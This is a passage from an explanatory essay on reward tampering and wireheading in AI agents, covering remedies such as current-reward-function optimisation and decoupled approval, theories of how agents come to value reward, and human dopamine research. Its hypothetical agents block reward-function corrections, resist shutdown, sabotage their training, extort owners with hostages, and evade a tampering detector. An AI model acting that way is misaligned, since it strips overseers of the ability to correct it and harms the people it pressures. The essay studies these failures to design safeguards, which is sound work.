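The remedies in this literature work by removing causal links, as the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out. For tampering with the reward function, the main one is current-reward-function optimisation, the method of the observation-utility agent, which scores possible futures with its current scoring system. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. An ordinary agent at time k chooses actions to maximise

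Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

where S_t is the state at a future time t and Θ_t is whatever reward function is in force by then. The modified agent maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

where Θ_k is the reward function it has now. Its actions can change later reward functions but not that one. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe the difference as one between simulating evaluations and evaluating simulations.

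The agent still has to decide what to assume about its own future behavior. Suppose the parcel robot sorts 500 parcels a day. Tonight, its supervisor plans to change the counter's rule so that only express parcels count, after which the robot would sort just 200 a day. The robot could block the change, but this would take time in which it could have sorted 50 parcels. Under today's rule, it might score the two days like this:

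| What the robot assumes about tomorrow | Allow the change | Block the change |
|---|---|---|
| It will follow whatever rule is in force | 500 + 200 = 700 | 450 + 500 = 950 |
| It will follow today's rule regardless | 500 + 500 = 1,000 | 450 + 500 = 950 |

A robot that makes the realistic assumption blocks the change. Everitt and colleagues call this variant "TI-considering", where TI stands for time-inconsistency, the tendency to want different things at different times. It protects its reward function from accidents and hackers as well as from its owners. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

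The "TI-ignoring" variant assumes it will keep following its current reward function. It has no reason to change or protect that function, so it walks past the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds. But it also won't defend its reward function against a hacker. It may waste effort, for example by carrying rocks into the goal area and then carrying them out again after the correction. Correcting the agent also doesn't correct any machines it has built to help it.

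Both variants need assumptions that could fail. The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The function must also score the state of the world, not itself. The claim that the TI-considering variant only wants to preserve its reward function further assumes that the function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter the function to learn from the user's reaction.

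This remedy requires the agent to be able to apply its reward function to futures it has only imagined. Everitt and Hutter think this probably takes an agent with an explicit world model, and they leave open how to do it without one. An agent that can consult only its own learned predictor of reward will inherit that predictor's mistakes. The agent therefore needs more access to the rule that computes reward, though not the power to change it, and designers can't use this remedy if they hide that rule completely.

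Another remedy, which Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, does hide the true reward. The agent tries to satisfy an intended reward function that it never observes, using what people say and do as evidence about it. The agent has no reason to tamper with the intended function because nothing it does can change it, rather than because the function is hidden. It may still want better evidence, and could forcefully interrogate the user to get it. The designers also have to specify how people's behavior relates to what they want, because an agent that never sees the true reward can't learn that relationship from data.

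None of this stops an agent from faking the inputs to its reward function. To prevent that, Everitt and colleagues turn to Hibbard's proposal to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. The reward function must then be able to interpret those beliefs. Suppose one version of the agent's model represents 90% confidence that a parcel is in the right bin as (0.9, 0.1), and an updated version represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the old version would reward the opposite behavior in the new one.

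### Evidence from somewhere else

An agent that wants to do the right thing may still have a broken reward sensor. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a house robot that steps into the shower, short-circuits its sensor and sees the maximum reward. They give each state s a true reward ṙ(s) and an observed reward

r̂(s) = C_s(ṙ(s))

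where C_s describes what the faulty channel does in that state. Ordinary noise averages out over many readings, but this error is the same every time the robot takes a shower.

The no-free-lunch theorem in "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" shows that if any true rewards and any corruption are possible, no agent can do well in every case. Every world has a mirror image in which each true reward ṙ becomes 1 − ṙ and the corruption changes so that the agent sees exactly the same things. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and if it earns a total true reward of G over t steps in one, it earns t − G in the other.

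Let M and m be the most and the least that any agent could earn in the original world. The best possible total in the mirror world is then t − m. The agent falls short of the best by M − G in the original world and by (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These shortfalls add up to M − m, the largest shortfall possible in either world, so at least one of them must be half of that or more. For the house robot, either showering or baking cakes might be a trap, and it can't tell which from its readings.

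Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can fail even if it treats reward as evidence, as in the value reinforcement learning that Everitt and Hutter had proposed a year earlier, and the designers can promise that only a few states are corrupt. Even in worlds where the agent can reach any state and good states are plentiful, it can settle in a corrupt state and lose almost everything. With ten states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.9 per step out of a maximum of 1.

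In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the shower breaks the sensor, the agent's only reading of the shower's reward comes from a broken sensor. Suppose the robot reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, and knows that at most one of the two rooms corrupts readings. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. But if the robot can also read each room's reward from the other room, and those readings match the first ones, the true rewards must be 0 and 1, because any other values would require both rooms to corrupt its readings.

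More generally, the agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from somewhere known to be safe, or from more than 2q places when at most q are corrupt. In the second case, it can take a majority vote. The parcel robot needs reports from three places if at most one of them corrupts its readings. At the counter, it may see a high reward for standing there, but if the reports of that reward at the belt and in the office are both zero, it can discount the counter's reading. This works for faulty sensors, where the error depends on where the agent is, but not if the supervisor is mistaken about counters and gives the same wrong answer everywhere.

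Hiding the signal can remove this evidence. A robot that can't see its reward readings can't notice or report that the reading at the counter doesn't match the others, and training continues on the corrupt number. A display alone doesn't solve the problem, because it shows only the reward for the robot's current situation, and a robot that wants points could use it to learn that rigging the counter gets it more points. Whether the display helps depends on what the robot already wants, which its designers may not know.

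If the agent can't get evidence from elsewhere, it can still limit the damage by optimising less hard. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that picks a random state whose observed reward is above some threshold and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are common, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step on average.

### Decoupled approval

The idea of learning about one situation while in another led to an algorithm that researchers could test with neural networks. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, replace reward with a supervisor's approval of an action, which should already take the action's long-term consequences into account. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, and asks the supervisor about the other. The update is

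θ ← θ + α d̃ ∇log π(k|s)

where k is the action it asked about, α is the step size and d̃ is the approval that arrives, which may be corrupt.

Suppose the parcel robot is equally likely to sort or tamper. The supervisor's approval is 1 for sorting and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the approval received on that step. If the robot gets feedback on the action it carries out, it receives 1 for sorting and 10 for tampering, so training strengthens tampering. With decoupling, the robot tampers on half of the steps whichever action it asks about, which adds an average of 5 to the feedback on each action. The average is then 6 for sorting and 5 for tampering, and the difference of 1 is the same as with uncorrupted feedback. In the general proof, the corruption cancels out of the average update for the same reason.

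The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The simulator stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push around or throw. An episode counts as tampering if the feedback is ever wrong by more than 10. These are the results for a task in which the agent could also unlock a door to reach a larger apple:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
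|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learner with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true reward that it couldn't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is presumably accidental. Most of the improvement came from using approval and optimising only one step ahead. Those agents still threw a block if they came across one, but they didn't go looking for them. Decoupling then at least halved the remaining tampering by changing which action the feedback applied to, without hiding anything from the agent.

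Punishing the tampering that a detector catches can teach an agent to evade the detector. The detector caught all the tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

The approval in these experiments came from a network trained on the true reward, so no person judged the actions. The proof also assumes that tampering raises the feedback for every action equally. If the parcel robot persuades its supervisor that tampering is a good idea, approval rises specifically for tampering and the guarantee no longer holds. Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real settings. A few months later, Everitt and colleagues listed decoupled feedback as one way to help an agent learn the right reward function, and said the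 next step for their own remedies was to develop practical, scalable algorithms.

### Concealment as a security measure

The case for hiding the reward function has a precedent in Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Doug Lenat built in the late 1970s. Eurisko could change its own rules and goals to make discoveries. One rule did nothing but find highly rated rules and list itself among those that deserved credit for them. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, reports that Lenat solved such problems by separating the code for the reward function from the code that Eurisko could modify. Yampolskiy expects hidden or hardwired reward functions to work for early systems and for any agent less capable than people.

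Lenat's fix stopped Eurisko from *changing* the code. In a diagram, this removes the arrow from the decision to the reward function, and with it the incentive to tamper. Encryption can do the same if it prevents the agent from forging a reward. But encryption that only prevents the agent from reading its reward removes just the dotted arrow.

That kind of secrecy can still be useful, because an agent has to find a way to tamper with its reward before it can do so. Everitt and Hutter imagine an automated system administrator that notices an almost perfect correlation between its reward and a variable in the computer's memory. It changes the variable, its reward rises sharply, and it encrypts the system so that nobody can undo the change. Without access to its reward, it couldn't have noticed the correlation.

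Suppose that one of 1,000 switches in the warehouse makes the parcel counter jump by 9,999, and that trying a switch takes as long as sorting one parcel. With a display, the robot can try the switches one by one and stop when the count jumps, after about 500 tries on average. Without a display, it never finds out which switch worked. But if it knows that such a switch exists, each new one is worth at least 9,999/1,000, or about 10 points, compared with 1 for a parcel, so it should try them all. With a million switches, the first try is worth only about 0.01 points, and the robot should go back to sorting. Hiding the display therefore protects the counter if there are too many switches to try, but only until the robot learns which one works from another source, such as a manual.

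Hiding the signal only protects against planned tampering. If the robot hits the right switch by accident during training, the update still makes that action more likely.

A variant of the proposal lets the agent see its reward but encrypts the calculation behind it. This is weaker against an agent that learns, because each reward it sees gives it evidence about the calculation. Encryption may still make loopholes harder to find than if the agent could read the code.

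Yampolskiy gives three reasons why hiding the reward function from a superintelligent system is likely to backfire. The restriction may make the system less capable than an unrestricted rival. The system is likely to break the security or get someone else to do so. And if it realises that its designers have deliberately limited its access, it may try to influence them by any means.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the last danger with a household robot whose owner rewards it by remote control. The remote works only with the owner's fingerprint and sends rewards over an encrypted channel. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever it gets less than the maximum reward. The encryption works perfectly, but the robot can still affect its reward by influencing the owner.

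## How a learning agent comes to value the signal itself

The household robot that takes its owner's records hostage already wants reward, and the parcel robot that seized its counter cared at least somewhat about the counter's reading. Decision theory and causal diagrams can show what agents with these goals will do, but not how they came to have them. An agent starts training without goals, and by the end it might care about its reward, sorted parcels, or both.

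Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI safe if it is built like the human brain, argues that an agent can want reward only if its world model contains a concept of reward. Credit assignment, the process that decides what gains value when reward arrives, must then mark that concept as good. If either condition fails, the agent won't want reward for its own sake, however much it earns.

### A concept, and credit for it

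Byrnes argues that we can only like things we have a concept of. People can't like a pattern they have never noticed, or plan to bring it about, even if they would enjoy it once they came across it.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a learning agent as a planner that works out how to get what it desires and a little demon that sees the reward signal and edits the planner's desires to match it. In a real system, the desires are learned predictions of reward and the demon is the update that trains them. If the agent values an event at 10 points and the event brings a reward of −5, the demon makes the event less desirable. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it relies on crude rules, such as changing the value of whatever the agent is thinking about.

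A rule this crude can credit the wrong thing. Byrnes gives the example of someone who wins a prize and credits their lucky underwear. Similarly, if the parcel robot gets an unexpectedly high reward while thinking about a parcel, parcels become more appealing to it. If it is also thinking about its score, the score becomes more appealing too.

Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, where an agent wants more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, where it wants only reward. He expects this kind of learning to favor the weak drive, because food, friendship and everything else the agent is thinking about also get some of the credit. Almost all people seem to have the weak drive, if wanting to feel good counts as wanting reward, since they also care about other things.

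Like Cohen, Byrnes expects a wireheading agent to be dangerous rather than idle, because it would first make sure nobody could shut it down and repair the fault. If the drive to wirehead is weak, the agent's other desires compete with it, which gives designers some hope of avoiding a catastrophe. But the agent might modify itself to make the drive stronger.

Knowing where reward comes from isn't enough to create the drive. Byrnes has never taken cocaine, but he has read neuroscience papers about what it does in the brain. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, yet he feels little urge to try it. He thinks this is because credit assignment hardly responds to a description of cocaine but responds strongly to the experience of using it, which is how people become addicted.

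A parcel robot that has read the maintenance manual could likewise know how to set its counter to 9,999 without wanting to. It scores the plan with its current learned values, which may differ greatly from the reward it knows the plan would bring, and it would correct those values only by trying the plan. So inferred access is less dangerous than it looked in the parcel robot's bet, where the robot already gave some weight to the reading. But a robot that already values points could use the manual to get them.

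An agent with no interest in reward can still have a reason to tamper with its training. Byrnes doesn't mind if his taste in ice cream changes, but he would mind if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. Similarly, a robot that wants sorted parcels might cut the cable to the training software so that no future update could remove that desire. Byrnes expects planning agents to sabotage their training by default, unless they come to endorse it. The robot needs to know that training changes what it wants, but it doesn't need to know its score.

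### Timing, priors and finders keepers

Even if an agent has a concept of reward, the concept may get little of the credit. One reason is that the reward signal itself arrives too late if credit goes mainly to thoughts that come just before the surprise.

Byrnes illustrates how much timing matters with a man who is thinking about last night's television when somebody punches him in the back. His attention has to jump to his back before credit assignment runs, or he would learn to expect back pain whenever he thought about the program. The delay can also be much longer. People who feel sick develop an aversion to what they tasted a few hours earlier, because the neurons that represent tastes stay in a special state for hours after they fire. A designer could therefore make a reward reading more or less likely to get credit by changing when it appears.

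Credit assignment can also have built-in priors that favor some cues over others. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but not the other way round. Byrnes suggests that the part of the brain that predicts nausea may receive information about tastes but not sounds. He also suspects that credit assignment favors simple functions of sensory input over abstract concepts. That would make an agent less likely to come to value an abstract concept like "my reward signal". But a number on a display is a very simple sensory input, so the same bias could make observed access riskier than inferred access.

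Byrnes calls the remaining consideration "finders keepers". Once an agent has a concept that predicts a reward well, the reward is no longer surprising, so concepts learned later get no credit for predicting it. Children learn early that eating candy is rewarding. They may later learn that certain signals in their brains predict the same reward, but that doesn't make them want the signals, because candy already predicts it.

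Psychologists know this effect as blocking. In the 1960s, Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise meant a shock, then added a light to the noise. The rats learned very little about the light. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule that explains why. In a slightly simplified form, the value V of each cue that is present changes by

ΔV = α(λ − ΣV)

where λ is the reward that arrives, ΣV is the total value of all the cues present, and α is the cue's learning rate. The term in brackets is a reward prediction error that all the cues share.

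Suppose the parcel robot receives a reward of 1 for each correctly sorted parcel, and α is 0.2. Without a display, the value it gives a sorted parcel rises to 0.2 after one parcel, 0.36 after two and 0.89 after ten. After the tenth parcel, its supervisors install a display that goes up by one with every parcel. Only 0.11 of the reward is still unexplained, and further learning divides it equally between the two cues, so the value of the parcel approaches 0.95 and the value of the display approaches 0.05. If the display had been there from the start, each would have approached 0.5.

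The learning rates can represent a prior. If α were 0.05 for the display and 0.2 for the parcel, a display present from the start would end up with a value of 0.2 instead of 0.5.

Blocking protects the robot only while rewards match its predictions. Suppose it accidentally bumps the counter when there is no parcel in sight. The display jumps and a reward of 10 arrives. The robot had predicted only 0.05 from the display, so the error is 9.95 and the display's value rises by 0.2 × 9.95 = 1.99, to about 2.04. After one accident, the display's value is more than twice that of a parcel. As with a person trying cocaine, the change comes from experiencing the reward, and reading about it in a manual would not have had the same effect.

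### When the reading predicts reward better

Blocking also works best if the older cue predicts reward almost perfectly. Otherwise, some prediction errors remain, and Byrnes notes that a better predictor can still displace the older cue.

A simple regression illustrates how the credit might be divided. It is an invented example and doesn't describe any real system. On each trial, the reward R is either +1 or −1, with equal probability. The robot has two cues, also coded +1 or −1. F is whether the parcel looks correctly sorted, and M is the robot's reading of its reward. F has a correlation of 0.8 with the reward, which means that it matches on 90% of trials. M has a correlation of c. The two cues make their mistakes independently. The robot's critic predicts

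R = w_F F + w_M M

and the weights that minimise its average squared error are

w_F = 0.8(1 − c²)/(1 − 0.64c²)

w_M = 0.36c/(1 − 0.64c²)

| Correlation of the reading with reward (c) | How often the reading matches | Weight on the parcel | Weight on the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0 |

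The agent gives all the credit to an exact reading, even if the parcel matches the reward on 99% of trials, because the parcel adds no information to a cue that is never wrong. When the reading is blurred, improving the parcel cue changes the weights a lot. If the reading matches the reward on 90% of trials and the parcel on 99%, the weights are about 0.92 on the parcel and 0.08 on the reading.

Blurring an agent's view of its reward signal could lead it to attribute more of its reward to the task, especially if it is good at recognising when it has done the task well. But the agent will still give the blurred reading some weight unless that reading predicts reward no better than chance. The blur must also affect only what the agent sees, because noise in the training reward would make success at the task a worse predictor too.

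If the robot makes many small updates, its weights move towards the values in the table wherever they began. A robot that sorted parcels for a month before it got an exact display would still eventually shift its credit to the display. That head start would last only if both cues were perfect, because the robot would then have no errors left to correct.

The regression leaves out timing. It assumes the robot gets its reading early enough to predict the reward. A reading that arrived after the reward would get less credit.

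It also leaves out planning. A weight measures how well a cue predicts reward, but a planner can also work out how to produce the cue. If the robot paints a high number on its display, no reward follows and the weight on the reading falls. If it rigs the counter, the reading and the reward rise together, which confirms that the reading is worth pursuing. The regression can't represent this difference because it contains no actions.

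The regression also does not account for later self-inspection. A capable robot with a smudged display might find the exact reward in the training computer's memory, which would raise c from 0.5 to 1 without any decision by its designers.

### Leaving reward out of the world model

If a blurred reading gets less credit, designers could go further and remove the reading altogether, as a reader of Byrnes's work proposed in a comment. The reader argued that people have a clear awareness of reward, so the brain must somehow feed it into their world model, but engineers could leave it out of an AI's inputs. The AI would then have no variable for its reward to aim at if it wanted to wirehead.

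The reader admitted that this works only as long as the AI doesn't hack into its own running program and look at the variables. He or she called the idea an unstable "hacky patch" and advised against relying on it, preferring to write the value function by hand so that the system needs no separate reward variable.

The proposal fits Byrnes's account, since a concept the agent doesn't have can't get credit. But the parcel robot could still infer its score from its surroundings.

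Omitting the score from the robot's observations might delay the robot's discovery of it. If the robot discovers its score only after sorted parcels predict reward very well, blocking leaves little credit for the score. The delay would help much less if the robot's idea of a sorted parcel were a poor guide to its reward, or if the robot experimented with the memory cell it had just found and received a huge reward.

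Byrnes has suggested a more direct method, using interpretability tools to find the concept of reward in the agent's world model and fix its value at neutral. The agent can then know about its reward without wanting it, but the designers have to find the right concept in a large, unlabelled model that keeps changing. Byrnes thinks avoiding even a weak wireheading drive would probably take special techniques like this. He is less hopeful that keeping an agent unaware of its situation would stop it from sabotaging the process that edits its desires.

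All of this concerns agents that learn roughly as Byrnes thinks brains do, with an explicit world model and a separate system of learned values. He considers them a very different class of algorithm from language models, whose abilities he attributes mostly to imitation. He warns against extrapolating from one to the other in *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety* (2026).

### Turner, Gwern and what reward does to a policy

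In a 2022 essay, Alex Turner reached a similar conclusion about a simpler kind of learner, a policy trained directly by updates like the one that made the parcel robot more likely to sort. Turner argued that reward shapes such a policy's thinking without becoming its goal.

Turner gives the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Receiving reward doesn't by itself create thoughts about reward, but someone who had already been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry" would have that thought strengthened, and might over time come to care about reward.

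Suppose a person presses a button to train a robot to put trash away, and the robot later learns that the button causes the updates. It could foresee that if it pressed the button, it would want to press it again. Turner sees no reason why the robot would want this, and thinks it would have a reason not to, because a robot that cares about putting trash away can predict that it would put away less trash if it became obsessed with the button.

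Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't mean training will produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but people don't care about that above all else.

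This reply works only while the parcel and the reward coincide. The parcel cue in the regression fails on 10% of trials, and on those trials a policy that follows an exact reading of its reward has an advantage over one that follows the parcel. So the better the grader matches the task, the weaker the selection for seeking reward.

Some learning algorithms have also been proved to end up maximising reward. Turner points out that the conditions for these proofs don't hold in real life, where an agent that tried every possible action would soon kill itself. If the conditions did hold, your own learning algorithm would force you to travel across the world to take whichever drug was most rewarding. In the discussion of *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes agrees that most algorithms would produce a reward maximiser given unlimited time in a finite, fully explored environment. Otherwise, he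 says, the trained agent might not care about its reward function, or even be aware of it.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied that even the simple algorithms Turner had in mind can produce agents that optimise reward. This can happen through meta-learning, in which training produces a network that itself learns. Gwern's example is a choice between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. A basic network with no inputs learns to choose left. If we then stop training and swap the levers, it keeps choosing left, because it has learned only a habit.

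A recurrent network that receives its history of rewards, like the one Wang and colleagues trained, can adapt while its weights are frozen. If the levers in a task swap payoffs, the network might choose the wrong lever five times and then abruptly change to the right one, because training gave it a model of how likely a swap is. Gwern concludes that this inner learner optimises reward, although the outer algorithm only reinforced whatever worked.

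The example shows that observed access to reward can turn a fixed habit into behavior that follows reward. But, as with the slot machines, it doesn't show that the network wants high readings. Gwern notes that engineers could replace the trained network with a simple rule that keeps the last choice if past rewards add up to a high enough total and switches otherwise. That rule would respond to reward in much the same way, but it would be strange to say it cares about reward.

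Removing the reward input might not entirely prevent this kind of learning. Gwern speculates that if training continued through many swaps, a large enough network without the input could learn to use its own weight updates as a record of its rewards. Its behavior could then depend on reward it never received as an input.

If Turner is right, letting an agent read its reward matters to the extent that it makes the agent think about reward when reward arrives. Early access would then be the most dangerous, because the agent wouldn't yet have other values to compete with those thoughts. Turner similarly advises keeping the button away from the AI until the AI can predict the effects of pressing it. If Gwern is right, giving an agent its reward history across many changing tasks should make it track reward, and withholding the history should make it less adaptable.

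A fair test would need to separate reward from the task. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Researchers could train some agents with a reward input and others without, in both fixed and changing tasks, and then offer them that choice. The lever experiment doesn't separate the two, because the task is to choose the lever that gives reward.

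In the original essay, Turner assumed that an agent would develop other values before it learned what reward was. In a later essay, he says that this overlooked language models, which already have the concept of reward before reinforcement learning starts. Training could then strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. Models may also have picked up the stereotype that smart AIs always try to get reward, and may act accordingly. For both reasons, Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. Hiding the reward number from such a model would not remove its concept of reward.

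Turner argues in the later essay that reward hacking doesn't refute the thesis. A model that hardcodes the answers to a test has found an unintended solution, but it may not care about the reward signal. Even if it writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how people write about AI. It might also want reward as a means to something else. Turner still predicts that standard training alone won't produce a system that both chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks and tries to influence the signal itself. Experiments are needed to find out how often language models seek reward in practice.

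### Desires fitted too loosely or too closely

Even if an agent's desires don't automatically match its reward, designers use the reward to give it useful desires, so keeping the two apart for safety has a drawback. Byrnes points out that if MuZero's reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) presents this as a dilemma. Each update brings the agent's desires closer to the reward function, including any mistakes in it. If human feedback is part of the reward, an agent whose desires closely match it might kidnap people's families to extort positive feedback. Wireheading is a special case of the same problem. Byrnes compares the pressure in this direction to that of a river flowing toward the sea.

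Designers could stop updating the agent's desires at some point but let it keep learning facts. A person can learn that Kampala is the capital of Uganda without changing what they want. Byrnes thinks that stopping all updates to desires after a fixed time is too crude, but that blocking particular updates might help.

An agent might also block updates itself. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted. An AI that understood its own training could similarly avoid experiences that would change its desires. This is good if its desires are the ones its designers intended, but otherwise it prevents the designers from correcting them.

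Byrnes hypothesises that the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings only when those people are physically present, though it can still use what it has learned when we think about someone far away. Human compassion may depend on this limit, because it keeps us from learning to stop caring about absent friends just because we can cheat them without seeing them suffer.

If an agent's desires are fitted too loosely, it may keep whatever it happened to learn first, which may depend on the order of its training or even on chance. Byrnes considers it a greater problem that a desire may rest on a vague concept, which the agent may have to apply to situations its training never covered. Suppose it wants "human flourishing". When people consider a strange new case, they can check how they feel about it, which draws on the brain's own reward function. An AI without similar instincts can't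 do this, so it might extend the concept in a way that horrifies us.

Correcting a planning agent's mistakes after they happen may not work either. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes notes that the true reward corrects the agent's values only after it has acted, which is too late if the plan was to rewrite the reward function or copy itself to another computer.

Noise might be a compromise. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has suggested that it might lead an AI to learn a simple concept of human values rather than a more complicated model of how people collected the training data. Blurring the reading had a similar effect in the regression. Byrnes is skeptical because he doubts that the concept we want is always the simpler one. He expects an AI to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", for example, because people's annoyance depends directly on whether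 they notice being misled.

Hiding the reward from an agent has limited effect, because the reward still shapes what the agent wants. If the counter gives the parcel robot a point whenever its supervisor *thinks* a parcel is in the right bin, the robot can learn to value convincing the supervisor, even if it never sees a score.

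## What people can feel of their brain's reward signals

People may be in a similar position to a parcel robot that never sees its score. Their brains appear to learn from a signal that people never see as a number, although pleasure, desire and disappointment seem to be related to it. How much people can learn about the signal from these feelings depends partly on what the signal is.

### What dopamine neurons signal

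In the 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys receiving drops of juice. When the juice was unexpected, the neurons fired a burst. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue came before the juice, the neurons fired at the cue and no longer responded to the juice. If the cue appeared but no juice followed, their firing dipped when the juice was due.

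We would expect this pattern from a reward prediction error, like the one that trains the parcel robot. *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014) cites similar recordings from people, as well as brain scans showing matching activity in the ventral striatum, an area that receives dopamine.

There is also evidence that the signal causes learning. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons just as a fully predicted reward arrived. The rats learned about a new cue they would otherwise have ignored because of blocking, the effect that stopped Kamin's rats from learning about the light.

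Even if you could observe your own dopamine perfectly, you wouldn't have a complete view of your reward. You could tell whether things were going better than expected, but not how well they were going. For example, you would see nothing when your salary arrived on the usual day.

Researchers still dispute whether dopamine signals prediction error. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues argued from experiments on mice that dopamine marks an event as worth finding a cause for, and that the animal then learns by looking back at what came before it. Earlier critics agreed that dopamine neurons respond to surprising rewards but argued that dopamine has a different function.

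### Wanting and liking

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish liking, the pleasure of getting something, from wanting, the pull of a reward or its cue. They think dopamine is mainly responsible for wanting.

Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. Rats with almost no dopamine still lick their lips at sugar, but they make no effort to eat and will starve unless someone feeds them. They seem to like food without wanting it. Addiction may be the reverse, with people wanting a drug more and more even if they enjoy it less.

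*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* traces wanting through a circuit that runs from dopamine neurons to the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, and then through the ventral pallidum. It proposes that hunger or drugs can change the strength of wanting in this circuit.

In an experiment from Berridge's laboratory, rats learned that a lever signaled a squirt of unpleasantly salty water, and they kept away from it. The researchers then made the rats crave salt for the first time in their lives. The rats went straight to the lever before they had tasted any salt in their new state. Nothing good had ever followed the lever, so past prediction errors couldn't have made it attractive. A planner with a world model might have done the same, so the experiment is evidence against only the simplest prediction-error accounts.

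A person might therefore be able to feel the reward, the expectation of it, the error in that expectation, the wanting or the liking. Being able to feel one of these doesn't necessarily mean being able to feel the others.

### Working for rewards that people don't notice

The most direct evidence that reward can work without awareness comes from a study of morphine. In *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991) let five volunteers with a history of injecting heroin earn one injection each weekday by pressing a lever 3,000 times. The dose stayed the same for a week.

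The volunteers didn't keep working for a placebo. Four of the five kept working for 3.75 mg of morphine, and all five did for 7.5, 15 and 30 mg. They also rated how much they liked the drug and tried to identify it. Their reports on 3.75 mg were no different from those on the placebo. The 30 mg dose was the only one they consistently said they liked and identified as "dope".

The parcel robot without a display is much like the volunteers on the lowest dose. The reward changes the robot's behavior, but the robot has no reading to report. Still, five people is a very small sample, and the volunteers may have had a faint feeling that the questionnaires missed.

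Heishman, Schuh and Schuster (2000), in *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, give some evidence that small doses of morphine are only weakly rewarding. They let five opioid users choose between working for morphine and working for money. When the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2, the users worked less for the smallest dose that had kept them working, but no less for the largest.

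In *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, Pessiglione (2007) flashed a picture of a pound or a penny between two masking images for 17, 50 or 100 milliseconds. People then squeezed a handgrip, and the harder they squeezed, the more of the coin's value they kept. They almost always saw the coin at 100 milliseconds and almost never at the shorter durations.

People squeezed harder for pounds at all three durations. At 50 and 100 milliseconds, but not at 17, the pound also produced more activity in the ventral pallidum and a larger change in skin conductance, a sign of arousal. The difference in grip remained when the analysis included only conditions in which people guessed the coin no better than chance.

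In a follow-up, *Splitting Motivation*, the coin appeared on one side of the visual field, so that only one half of the brain received the image. People squeezed harder for larger rewards only with the hand controlled by that half. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a person must first notice a reward and then decide to pursue it.

The evidence on hidden incentives is mixed. *Distinct neural responses to conscious versus unconscious monetary reward cues* (Bijleveld, Custers and colleagues, 2014) found that hidden rewards improved performance as much as visible ones, but through very different brain activity. Pessiglione had concluded that the same region was responsible for both. A student thesis that tried to control for awareness on every trial, *No Evidence for Unconscious Reward Priming Effects on Performance*, didn't find that hidden rewards improved performance.

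There is also no agreed test of awareness. *Unconscious learning of likes and dislikes is persistent, resilient, and reconsolidates* points out that someone who says they saw nothing may still do better than chance when forced to guess.

### Learning from cues that people can't see

People might also learn which cues lead to reward without seeing them. In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) flashed unfamiliar symbols at 20 people, again between masks. On each trial, participants chose between a safe response, which paid nothing, and a risky one. The risky response won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another and paid nothing after a third.

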